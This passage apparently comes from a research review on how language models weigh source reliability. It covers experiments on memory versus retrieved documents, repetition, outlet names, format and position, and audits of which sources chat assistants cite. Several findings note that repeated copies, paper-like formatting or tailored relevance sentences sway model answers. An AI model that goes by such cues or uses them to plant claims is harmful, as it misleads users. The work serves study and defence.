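The scores for source discernment are very low, but several features of the experiment's design made high scores less likely and may have ruled them out.

The models' first answers were correct in more than a third of the trials. A model that is rightly confident that a triangle has three sides has no reason to move from that answer, however reliable the news site is. Such trials add moves of zero at every level of reliability, which pushes the correlation towards 0. Overall, the models kept their first answer in 48% of the trials.

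All the sources were news sites, and many of the questions had nothing to do with news. An outlet's rating reflects how it reports current events, so it is a weak guide to whether the outlet would have the right figure for Angola's pupil-teacher ratio in 1984. On such questions, a model may be right to trust a good news site only slightly more than a poor one.

The answers were also numbers of very different sizes. A model could consistently move its answer halfway towards claims from good sites and a tenth of the way towards claims from poor ones, but its answers would still change by millions on a question about a population and by one or two on a question about a spider's legs. Ranking all these changes together hides much of the effect of the source, so even this model would score well below 1. Comparing pairs with the same question avoids this problem, and the results of 51% and 52%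 suggest that the effect really is small. But this comparison counts ties as half, so the results are also closer to 50% when models often keep their original answers.

Finally, the claim came in a single sentence from the user, so a careful model might doubt that the site had said it. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini on 2,000 combinations of question, claim and source. They told each model either that it had searched the web and verified the site's statement, or that it had found the statement as a search result.

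| Model | Basic prompt | "Verified" statement | Search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

None of these correlations differed significantly from 0 or from the correlation under the basic prompt, so suspicion of hearsay probably isn't the cause. But the check doesn't fully reproduce a real search, because the supposed search result was still one short line with no article, date or author. A page's full text gives a model more to judge.

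For these reasons, 0.03 does not mean 3% of perfect performance. All 13 scores were above 0 by more than their margin of error, so the models did respond to reliability, but only very slightly. The results fit those of Ahdritz and Kleiman better than they first appear to. Models can act on a stark contrast between two documents shown together, as with Britannica and 4chan, but a modest difference between two news sites shown separately barely affects their answers.

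### Memory against a document

Earlier research had mostly ignored the identity of the source and tested whether a model answers from memory or from a document it is given. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models of that time on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. Each model answered once from memory and again with a document in which the researchers had sometimes altered the answer. One original document correctly gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 45 mg when the researchers changed the document's figure to 45 mg, but stayed with 20 mg when they changed it to 3 mg or 300 mg.

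When GPT-4o's answer from memory was right and the document was wrong, it adopted the document's error 61% of the time. Claude 3 Opus did so 31% of the time, the lowest rate of the six models. When the document was right and the answer from memory was wrong, all six took the correct answer from the document at least 79% of the time. The models followed a document less often the further its figure was from their own answer. They also followed it less often when they had been more confident in that answer, but the effect was modest. A rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the first answer lowered the rate by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

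Both tendencies are sensible, and Wu and colleagues used confidence to improve the results. They had a model answer each question with and without a document, and compared its confidence in each answer with its usual confidence in that condition. They then kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75% on questions where either the memory or the document was right, but GPT-4o also rejected correct documents more often.

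GPT-4o was also tested in Learn2Discern, where it kept 87% of its correct answers after a false claim, compared with only 33% in Wu and colleagues' test. The questions and errors were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the most likely reason for the gap is how the false information was presented. Learn2Discern attributed a bare number to a website and asked the model what it thought now. Wu and colleagues supplied a passage of text and told the model to use it to answer the question, as retrieval systems commonly do. If that explains the gap, a high score for correct defence in Learn2Discern is weak evidence that a model will resist a false statement in a retrieved article.

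### Models released in 2026

The newest model in Learn2Discern is GPT-5, from August 2025. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) reports results for much newer models. It uses short fictional scenarios in which two observers disagree about a fact, such as where an object is or which version of a file is current. One observer's earlier reports were right seven times out of eight, and the other's four times out of eight.

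The model must name the observer with the better record in one conversation and choose which report to accept in another. The researchers then swap the two records, keep everything else the same and ask again. The effect is 100 percentage points if the records alone determine the choice, so that it flips every time, and 0 if the model ignores the records. The table gives results for six recent models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

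| Model | Named the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models correctly identified the more reliable observer, but the effect of this on their choices varied across the entire range. This is the clearest evidence that judging a source's reliability and using that judgement are separate abilities, because the information was in the prompt, the two questions were asked in separate conversations, and no model could have learned about the fictional events in training.

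The formula for track records in the first section shows how large the effect should be. An observer with seven correct reports out of eight has an expected reliability of 80%. One with four out of eight has an expected reliability of 50%, which makes their reports worthless as evidence. With nothing else to go on, a model should accept the better observer's report every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. Zhang and colleagues, however, set no correct answer, because the scenarios also contain other cues, such as the time of an event, and a low score could mean that a model gave priority to one of those. GPT-5.4, for instance, responded strongly to whether reports had independent origins. Even so, a model would need a strong reason to treat the two observers alike, as Qwen3.8 did in every scenario.

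Reasoning may account for part of the spread. The researchers turned reasoning off for Qwen3.8 and the other models they ran on their own machines, but used the providers' own settings for the commercial models. It is also too early to conclude that GPT-6 Sol has solved the problem, because the scenarios gave each observer's record in numbers. With a real web page, a model has to recall or infer how reliable the source is before it can weight it correctly, a step this test leaves out.

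Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing the prompt, without adding new evidence, could make three Qwen models use their judgement of reliability when they answer. Repeating the relevant facts in plain prose after the scenario raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5 27B and from 5 to 14 points in Qwen3.6 27B. Arranging the same facts as a structured list made no clear further difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence alongside the list raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5 9B, the effect stayed below 1 point with every prompt, although this model too could usually name the better observer. The rule evidently works only for some models, so anyone relying on such a prompt should test it on the model they use.

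The same gap appears when the warning sign is in a source's evidence rather than its record. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated a figure such as customer retention. In one version, an analyst put retention at 49% while the others put it at around 82%. The analyst cited a study of 2,400 customers with a confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. A sample that size should give an interval about four points wide, so this one is impossible.

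Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 identified the impossible interval every time when they were shown only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review. When Opus was shown the full discussion, it questioned the interval in its written reasoning only 15% of the time, and in about two thirds of those cases it still endorsed the analyst. Pradhan and Goley measured reliance on the analyst on a scale from 0, where the model follows the other sources, to 1, where it adopts the analyst's figure. Across three subjects, Opus scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.48 and 0.58, so it relied on the analyst somewhat less when the statistics were impossible.

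Giving Opus a checklist of the exact statistical checks to perform lowered its reliance on the impossible statistics to 0.28, but also lowered its reliance on the valid ones to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce general scepticism instead of selective judgement. Their figures for GPT-5.4 are more encouraging, with reliance falling from 0.48 to 0.26 on the impossible statistics and only from 0.58 to 0.54 on the valid ones. But an analyst with a new set of sources can't specify the flaw in advance, as the checklist did.

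## What sways a model when sources disagree?

When two documents contradict each other and a model gives little weight to their reliability, something else must determine its answer. Experimenters look for it by changing one feature of a document, such as its tone or the name above it, and checking whether the answer changes. Models often don't tell users that the documents disagree. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models read about 1,000 words containing two contradictory answers to a question, and almost always gave one without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for only a name, but the models still didn't mention most contradictions when the researchers removed that instruction.

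### Relevance to the question

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) asked a model contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave it one web passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", told it to use only those passages, and counted how often its answer matched each one. They then had another model edit the "yes" passages. Adding an opening sentence to state that the text was about the question made the answer match the passage substantially more often, although the sentence contained no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the style more neutral or technical either made no difference or made the answer match less often.

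Some of the other edits for relevance are harder to interpret. For example, one added a sentence stating the passage's conclusion, which also made it clearer which answer the passage supported. The passages had no web address or date, so the five models, which included GPT-4 and Claude Instant, had little besides the text to judge them by. All five models are long out of date. But the result showed that publishers could gain influence over answers by tailoring pages to models, as they already do for search engines, without making the pages more accurate.

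### Tone and format

Later evidence on tone is mixed. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) rewrote 50 celebrity-gossip articles in the style of serious news and found only small, inconsistent changes in how often models judged them fake. GPT-5.2 wrongly called 11 of the 50 fake before the rewriting and 16 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. But *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which a persuasive tone influenced models substantially.

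Format seems to matter more. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave misleading information to AI agents that write research reports. On average, the agents adopted the false conclusion 61% of the time when the information was formatted as a research paper, 53% as a blog, 44% as a news article and 38% as a social media post. Trusting papers more than social media posts is reasonable, but anyone can make misleading information look like a paper.

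### Names and official labels

The agents also adopted false conclusions more often from high-authority sources (61%) than from low-authority ones (46%). Some difference is justified, so the rate for low-authority sources is more worrying than the gap.

When Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models with fictional facts, 11 favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, whether a fact had a source label mattered far more than which label it had. Attributing a fact to a government agency raised the probability of the matching answer by 30 percentage points when the competing fact had no source, but by only 3 points when it came from a social media account.

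*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of news stories with the same content but the names of different real outlets, asking which story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models consistently favoured certain outlets. This isn't a fault in itself, since the name was the only useful difference between the stories. A second test used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, and most models favoured left-leaning and centrist names even when the articles came from right-leaning outlets. Telling the models not to be biased had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

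Some of the models' preferences were sensible. They chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers but 19% for papers on computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the researchers wrote the source's name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its handle on the social network X.

Source names still sway newer models. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as agents that search for products, hotels and scholarly papers. The researchers swapped the web addresses and source names of two items that met the same requirements. All twelve models chose the same item more often when it carried a favoured site's name, by 9 to 21 percentage points for scholarly papers and 19 to 65 points for products.

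In ordinary searches, some agents chose worse items from favoured sites. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one. The agents typically took the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from an avoided one. With the sites reversed, they took the worse item 2% of the time. The sites' names may not explain all of this gap, because the items may also have differed in ways the list of requirements missed.

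Dates can also matter more than reliability. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models followed newer evidence more consistently than they followed explicit information about reliability. Favoring newer evidence works well for figures that get updated, such as last month's unemployment rate, but poorly for fixed facts such as the date of a battle.

### Repetition

A search often returns the same claim several times, but the pages may have copied one another. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that about 19% nearly duplicated an article from another outlet. It then showed four models news reports from invented outlets, containing false claims about invented people, and asked whether the claims were true. The models could not know that the claims were false, so the table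 shows how far the reports persuaded them.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

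Three copies of a report should persuade a model no more than the report alone does, but they persuaded Llama and Phi-4 far more. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference that could be chance. But it accepted every claim after three differently worded reports, which could just as well have been rewrites of one story. Replacing the invented outlets with Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News didn't make any of the models accept more claims.

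The note had no clear effect on Llama or Phi-4, but it had too strong an effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's acceptance rate fell to 0%, when it should have stayed at about 64%, the rate after a single report. The overreaction was smaller when Gemini could also answer "unsure". It then accepted 11% of the claims after a single report and none with the note.

These tests had no opposing source, but Schuster and colleagues set a table of facts from a government agency against a conflicting table from a social media account. When they repeated the social media table, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. The average shift was 34 percentage points if the two copies came from different accounts and 30 points if both came from the same account. When the researchers instead named both accounts above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's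 table. Repeating the text therefore influenced the models much more than naming a second account. Instructing them to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

Rewording can work in the same way. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) gave four models up to ten web passages opposing their initial answer to a contested question. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer on 63% of the questions when the passages came from different documents, and on 70% when they were paraphrases of a single document. The other three models showed the same pattern. Quality may explain part of the gap, because a language model wrote the paraphrases, while most of the web passages were weak and at least one was just a bibliography entry. Different documents were more effective when there were only one or two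 passages. Paraphrases also lost some of their advantage when Llama started with one passage on each side.

### Position in the prompt

Early models often overlooked facts in the middle of a long prompt. Newer ones have largely overcome this, according to *TimeStampEval* (2025), which cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4.1 can find a single fact anywhere in a million tokens. But even a model that finds every document can give the first one too much weight.

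*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each document contributed to a model's summary by testing how well different combinations of the documents predicted the summary's text. When the documents were about different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the summary by Llama 3.1 8B. With about three documents per question, an equal share would have been about a third. The first document also dominated in the other six models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

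The researchers traced the bias in Llama to its activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. When the prompt contained all the documents, the activations were consistently closer to those for the first document than the average across the separate documents was. Shifting them back towards that average raised accuracy from 20% to 39% on questions with conflicting dated evidence. The bias therefore arises while the model processes the documents, before it chooses the words of its answer.

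Position had less effect on yes/no answers. Naphade found that Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the passage supporting that answer came first instead of last.

### Agreement with the model's prior

A model should give its prior some weight. If two equally reliable sources contradict each other, their likelihood ratios cancel out, and Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. But a strong prior blocks corrections as well as errors. Metales and colleagues also tested claims that contradicted well-known facts. After three copies of a claim, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 16% of the false ones, compared with 76% of the false claims about invented people. But it also accepted only 11% of the claims that correctly updated a known fact. With three different wordings instead, it accepted 31% of the false claims and 41% of the correct updates. An analyst who needs recent figures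 could therefore get an outdated answer even after retrieving the right document.

Larger models may rely more on their priors. Naphade tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that documents shifted the larger models' answers less, though size explained only about half of the variation.

### Shortcuts despite knowing the facts

Models also rely on superficial clues when they know the relevant facts and have no documents to read. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten open-weight models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. Comparing the lengths a model gave produced the right answer substantially more often than asking the model to choose.

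The researchers tested what drove the models' choices by selecting questions on which each of several clues pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. The models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the more famous, so a model that got 60% right when fame was misleading would get 66% to 75% right when it was helpful. The order of the two names had a bigger effect. The smallest Qwen model was almost twice as likely to be right when the right answer was in the position it favoured.

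The largest models, with up to 32 billion parameters, relied more on their own figures, especially when those figures were accurate. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. But in many cases the models seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

### Possible explanations

A well-known website may be better than average, so a model could learn in training to rely on a site's name instead of checking its content. Song and colleagues tested this by training three small models to choose between products from two invented sites. They then gave the models pairs of equally good products. If one site had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models chose that site 70% to 75% of the time. If it had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. An association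 in the training data is therefore enough to create a preference, though commercial models may have acquired theirs in other ways.

Khan and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea, that models favour outlets whose names often appear alongside the phrase "journalistic standards". Counts from ten collections of training text did not match the models' preferences. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. The counts don't distinguish praise from criticism, so the models could still have learned the outlets' reputations from these texts.

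Names may also matter more when other information is missing. Song and colleagues tested this by adding the same suitable price to both products in a pair. This greatly reduced how often Tulu 3 8B chose the favoured site's product, from 88% of the time to 59%, but had little effect on Qwen3.5 27B, which went from 96% to 94%.

Another possible cause is that training rewards answers that follow the supplied text. Developers want assistants to use the documents they retrieve, and a model trained to do so may seldom take into account where a document came from. This would fit the effects of relevance and repetition, but none of these experiments compared models trained with and without such a reward. Khan and colleagues found that two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different preferences after different further training, so the later stages of training affect these preferences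 in some way.

Finally, a label may have little effect because it is a small part of a long prompt. Schuster and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since adding an account's name moved the answers much less than adding another copy of the table. But Song and colleagues found that in nine of eleven models, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the effect of revealing an item's source, which counts against it. Their search results were short, however, and a label might have less influence beside a long report. Neither team tested this directly by varying the length of the documents while keeping the labels the same.

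## Which sources do public AI assistants cite, and does the phrasing of the question matter?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the documents and the model only had to weigh them. Public assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity search the web, choose their own sources and link to them in their answers. Researchers audit these products by asking many questions and checking the links. In audits from 2025 and 2026, assistants seldom cited sites known for publishing falsehoods, but they often attached links that didn't support the statements beside them. The wording of a question can change which pages a search returns, but when auditors measured the credibility of the cited sites, they found that wording had little effect on it.

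### The page, the statement and the answer

An audit has to check separately whether a cited page supports the statement beside it, whether the page is reliable, and whether the statement is true. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, gives examples of each failure in answers about the news. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme Tagesschau calls Viktor Orbán's rule authoritarian and illiberal, but the Tagesschau page it linked to doesn't contain this description. Perplexity also stated that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostile reactions, citing a page that supported the statement but was a satirical column. Gemini denied that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, although two had spent nine months on the International Space Station after their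 spacecraft malfunctioned.

Readers can't judge an answer's sources by how well it is written. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that web-based answers with flagged sources were no worse than others in fluency, topicality or scope.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) scores news answers separately for source quality, factual accuracy and neutrality, using standards that journalists and policy experts helped to write. The four leading models tested had different weaknesses, so a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another. The source score depends only on the type of source and whether it is a state-controlled news outlet, so a retracted journal article scores the same as any other journal article. The source score also excludes answers that cite no sources, so a model that cites nothing on difficult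 questions loses no points for it.

### The quality of the cited pages

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded 3,996 pages that twelve systems cited or returned for 100 queries. The queries came in equal numbers from collections of shopping requests, multi-step factual questions, claims to check, debate topics and forum questions. Eight systems were language models with web search. The other four were Google Search, represented by its top five results, and three search tools made for AI systems (Exa, Tavily and Gensee).

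Each page received a score from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three concern the page's content: relevance to the query, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, openness about who owns the page, accountability of its author, the site's reputation and a clear layout. Each content measure counts one and a half times as much as each of the others towards the total, which has a maximum of 100.

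| System | Total | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Site's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Gensee | 81.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Exa | 80.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Google Search | 79.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
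| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Tavily | 78.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

GPT-5 was clearly ahead, with the best score on six of the eight measures, though several other systems found more relevant pages. The order of the rest is much less certain, because only 3.5 points separate third place from last, less than 0.2 on the five-point scale.

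A language model, Qwen-Plus, did the grading. Jin and colleagues calibrated it on 45 pages that two graduate students had graded by hand, and its scores differed from the students' by 0.4 to 0.9 points on average, depending on the measure. Random errors of this size largely cancel out over hundreds of pages, but a consistent preference for certain kinds of site would not. Loru and colleagues found that models have such preferences when they rate news outlets. One of the authors works with the company behind Gensee, which came third.

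Systems that used good sources did not always answer correctly. GPT-4o ranked fourth for its sources but gave the exact expected answer to only 5% of the multi-step questions, the lowest rate of any system that wrote answers. GPT-5's rate was 18%. Requiring an exact match probably made all these rates too low, and the comparison used only 20 questions.

In a more recent audit, *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put mental health questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results. Between 25 June and 20 July 2026, they asked each product 20 questions in English, each in two versions, five times per version, and recorded 10,972 citations.

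Government sites, commercial health sites and academic sources each received about 22% of the citations. Most of the rest went to charities, advocacy groups and non-profit hospitals, and fewer than 1% went to news outlets. Ten domains received 44% of all citations, so an error on one of their pages could reach many people. For questions about whether a treatment works, academic sources made up 57% of the citations. Commercial sites such as drugs.com and GoodRx had their largest share, 34%, for questions about medication.

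These categories describe who published a page, and a commercial site can be accurate. But the commercial share was highest where publishers have the strongest financial interest in readers' decisions, so an analyst who uses an assistant to collect evidence on drugs should check whether its sources are commercial.

### Support for the statements

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues examined which sites chat assistants cited and whether the cited pages supported the answers. In the second half of 2025, they tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT, Perplexity, and Qwen Chat, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, about health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. Each claim appeared in six prompts, for a total of 600 conversations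 per assistant.

The researchers rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check and excluded unrated sites. They then split each answer into single factual statements and had Llama 3.3 70B judge whether the cited pages supported them.

| Assistant | Sources per conversation | Credible | Low credibility | Conversations citing a disinformation site | Statements the cited pages support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
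| GPT-4o | 14 | 75% | 2.3% | 14% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71% | 2.0% | 15% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80% | 1.1% | 4% | 74% |

Only about one in 50 of GPT-5's rated sources had low credibility, but it cited so many sources that 15% of its conversations included a disinformation site. The second figure matters more to someone who reads whole answers. Citing such a site isn't always a mistake, since an assistant may link to one to show where a false claim began. Low-credibility pages supported at most 1.4% of any assistant's statements. Qwen Chat's failures were rare but more serious. When it cited a low-credibility site, about 60% of the statements in that answer relied on such sites.

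Questions about the war in Ukraine produced some of the worst results. The four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on this topic, roughly three quarters of them linked to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda.

Unsupported statements were a much more common problem than low-credibility sites. Between 14% and 26% of the statements had no support in the cited pages. If every answer contained ten statements, each with an independent 86% chance of support, only 22% of answers would be fully supported. Unsupported statements may still be true, and Vykopal and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate.

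The test was also easier than many real questions. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim, so a search could find their articles, and ChatGPT cited at least one fact-checking site in 89% of conversations. An analyst who asks about a little-known company or a new rumour may find no such article.

In the broadcasters' audit, 22 public media organisations in 18 countries tested free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, using 30 questions that audiences had asked. They collected the answers in May and June 2025, and their journalists evaluated 2,709 of them.

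| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing problems include missing links, links to pages that don't support the text, and false statements about where information came from. Gemini produced more than half of the answers with serious sourcing problems. Without its answers, the overall rate would have been about 18%. The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of all answers, fewer than had serious sourcing problems, so an answer can be accurate and still have poor sources.

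The journalists were often judging how an assistant had used their own employer's work, and at least one of the broadcasters is suing OpenAI. This may have made some journalists stricter about what counts as significant. That strictness can't easily explain the gap between Gemini and the other three assistants, because the same organisations judged all four.

Reuters asked the companies for comment, but its report in The Express Tribune (2025) gives earlier statements instead of direct replies. Google had said it welcomes feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working to reduce false output. Perplexity's website listed one of its "Deep Research" modes as 93.9% accurate. None of these statements addresses the audit's findings on sourcing.

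Later evidence from the broadcasters' project is limited. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish research organisation repeated the audit and presented similar results in January 2026. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026). All four assistants had changed by then, so the 72% is not a reliable estimate for Gemini today.

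### Why the cause of a poor citation is hard to find

An assistant may cite a poor page because the search returned nothing better, because the model didn't use a better page that the search returned, or because the publisher of a better page had blocked the assistant. Auditors usually see only the question, the answer and the links, so they can't tell which of these happened.

Access affects which outlets AI assistants cite. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) describes an audit of 100 news queries by the British think tank IPPR in October and November 2025. The BBC received 41% of the news citations in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in Perplexity, but none in ChatGPT or Gemini. The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers, and publishers can opt out of Gemini without losing their place in Google Search, which they could not do with AI Overviews at the time. Its absence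 from Gemini is unlikely to mean that Google rates it as unreliable, because AI Overviews is also a Google product. The Guardian, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, was the most-cited outlet in ChatGPT, but it was also the most cited in Gemini, so the agreement may not be the reason.

The displayed links are also an incomplete record of what an assistant read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages an assistant visits from those it cites. An assistant can also list pages that its answer doesn't refer to. In the broadcasters' audit, Perplexity listed nine pages under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three. The other six included articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak.

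Experimenters who control both the model and the search tool can measure the effect of each. Jin and colleagues connected two versions of DeepSeek, one with reasoning and one without, to either Tavily or Gensee. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's sources averaged 3.96 out of 5 across the eight measures with Tavily and 4.26 with Gensee. With reasoning, they averaged 4.28 with Tavily and 4.17 with Gensee. Switching to Gensee or adding reasoning raised the quality of the sources by about 0.3 points, but doing both brought no further gain. In one shopping query, the reasoning version searched again because Tavily's results missed some of the user's requirements.

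Companies can change any of these parts without notice. IPPR warned that the cited sources can change overnight, and *Answer Bubbles* (2026) notes that Google's results also vary with location, language and user profile. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second round a few months later. But the broadcasters used the free versions of the assistants in the second round, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from better models.

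### How a question becomes a set of sources

Suppose someone asks an assistant about the health risks of caffeine. The model turns the question into search terms, perhaps "caffeine health risks". The search engine ranks pages by how well they match those terms, so most of the top results are about risks. The model summarises them, and the reader gets only one side. An audit that checks links one at a time won't detect this, because every page may be reliable and every statement true and supported.

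An assistant asked about the risks of caffeine could avoid the problem by also searching for its benefits. Whether it should depends on what the user wants. Questions about risks and benefits mean different things, so different answers are appropriate. This becomes a problem when a user wants to know whether caffeine is healthy overall but asks about only one side.

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied how often people use one-sided search terms and how this affects their beliefs. They asked 768 people for their views on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, and then for a search term to learn more. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned to one side, depending on the topic. The terms tended to lean towards what people already believed, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). Few people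 seem to do this on purpose, as only 8% in a similar study about foods and drinks said they had chosen their term to confirm a belief.

The researchers then assigned search terms at random. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers mean healthier, people who searched Google for the benefits of caffeine rated it 5.06 afterwards, those who searched for its risks rated it 3.51, and those who searched for both rated it 4.43. To check that the results caused the difference, the researchers showed another group the same results whichever of the three terms they searched, and the ratings no longer differed. In another experiment, with 346 students, 52% of those who searched for benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

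Answers from ChatGPT had a similar effect. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people its response to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups' later beliefs about nuclear energy differed by 0.50 standard deviations. The difference had been larger with Google results (1.39), perhaps because ChatGPT's replies also mentioned the opposing view. But for crime rates, the difference was larger with ChatGPT (0.53) than with Google (0.29).

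ChatGPT 3.5 answered from memory in this experiment, so the result shows that a one-sided query can produce a one-sided answer even without a search. It doesn't show how a current assistant would turn the same query into search terms. A capable model may well search for both sides unprompted, which researchers could test by recording its searches.

### Believers, sceptics and worried parents

Vykopal and colleagues tested whether a user's stance affects which sources the assistants cite. Half of their prompts presented the user as a "fact-checker" who wanted to verify a claim, and half as a "claim believer" who wanted to confirm it.

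| Assistant | Low-credibility sources: fact-checker | Low-credibility sources: believer | Supported statements: fact-checker | Supported statements: believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8% | 2.7% | 83% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 84% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 0.8% | 0.6% | 86% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.0% | 1.1% | 73% | 75% |

The largest difference between the two roles in the share of low-credibility sources was 0.9 percentage points, for GPT-4o. At 14 sources per conversation, that is about one extra low-credibility source every eight conversations. Vykopal and colleagues conclude that believers' prompts slightly increase exposure to such sources, especially with the OpenAI models. They may be right, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two roles overlap for every assistant. The same claims appeared in both roles, so comparing the results claim by claim would be a more sensitive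 test.

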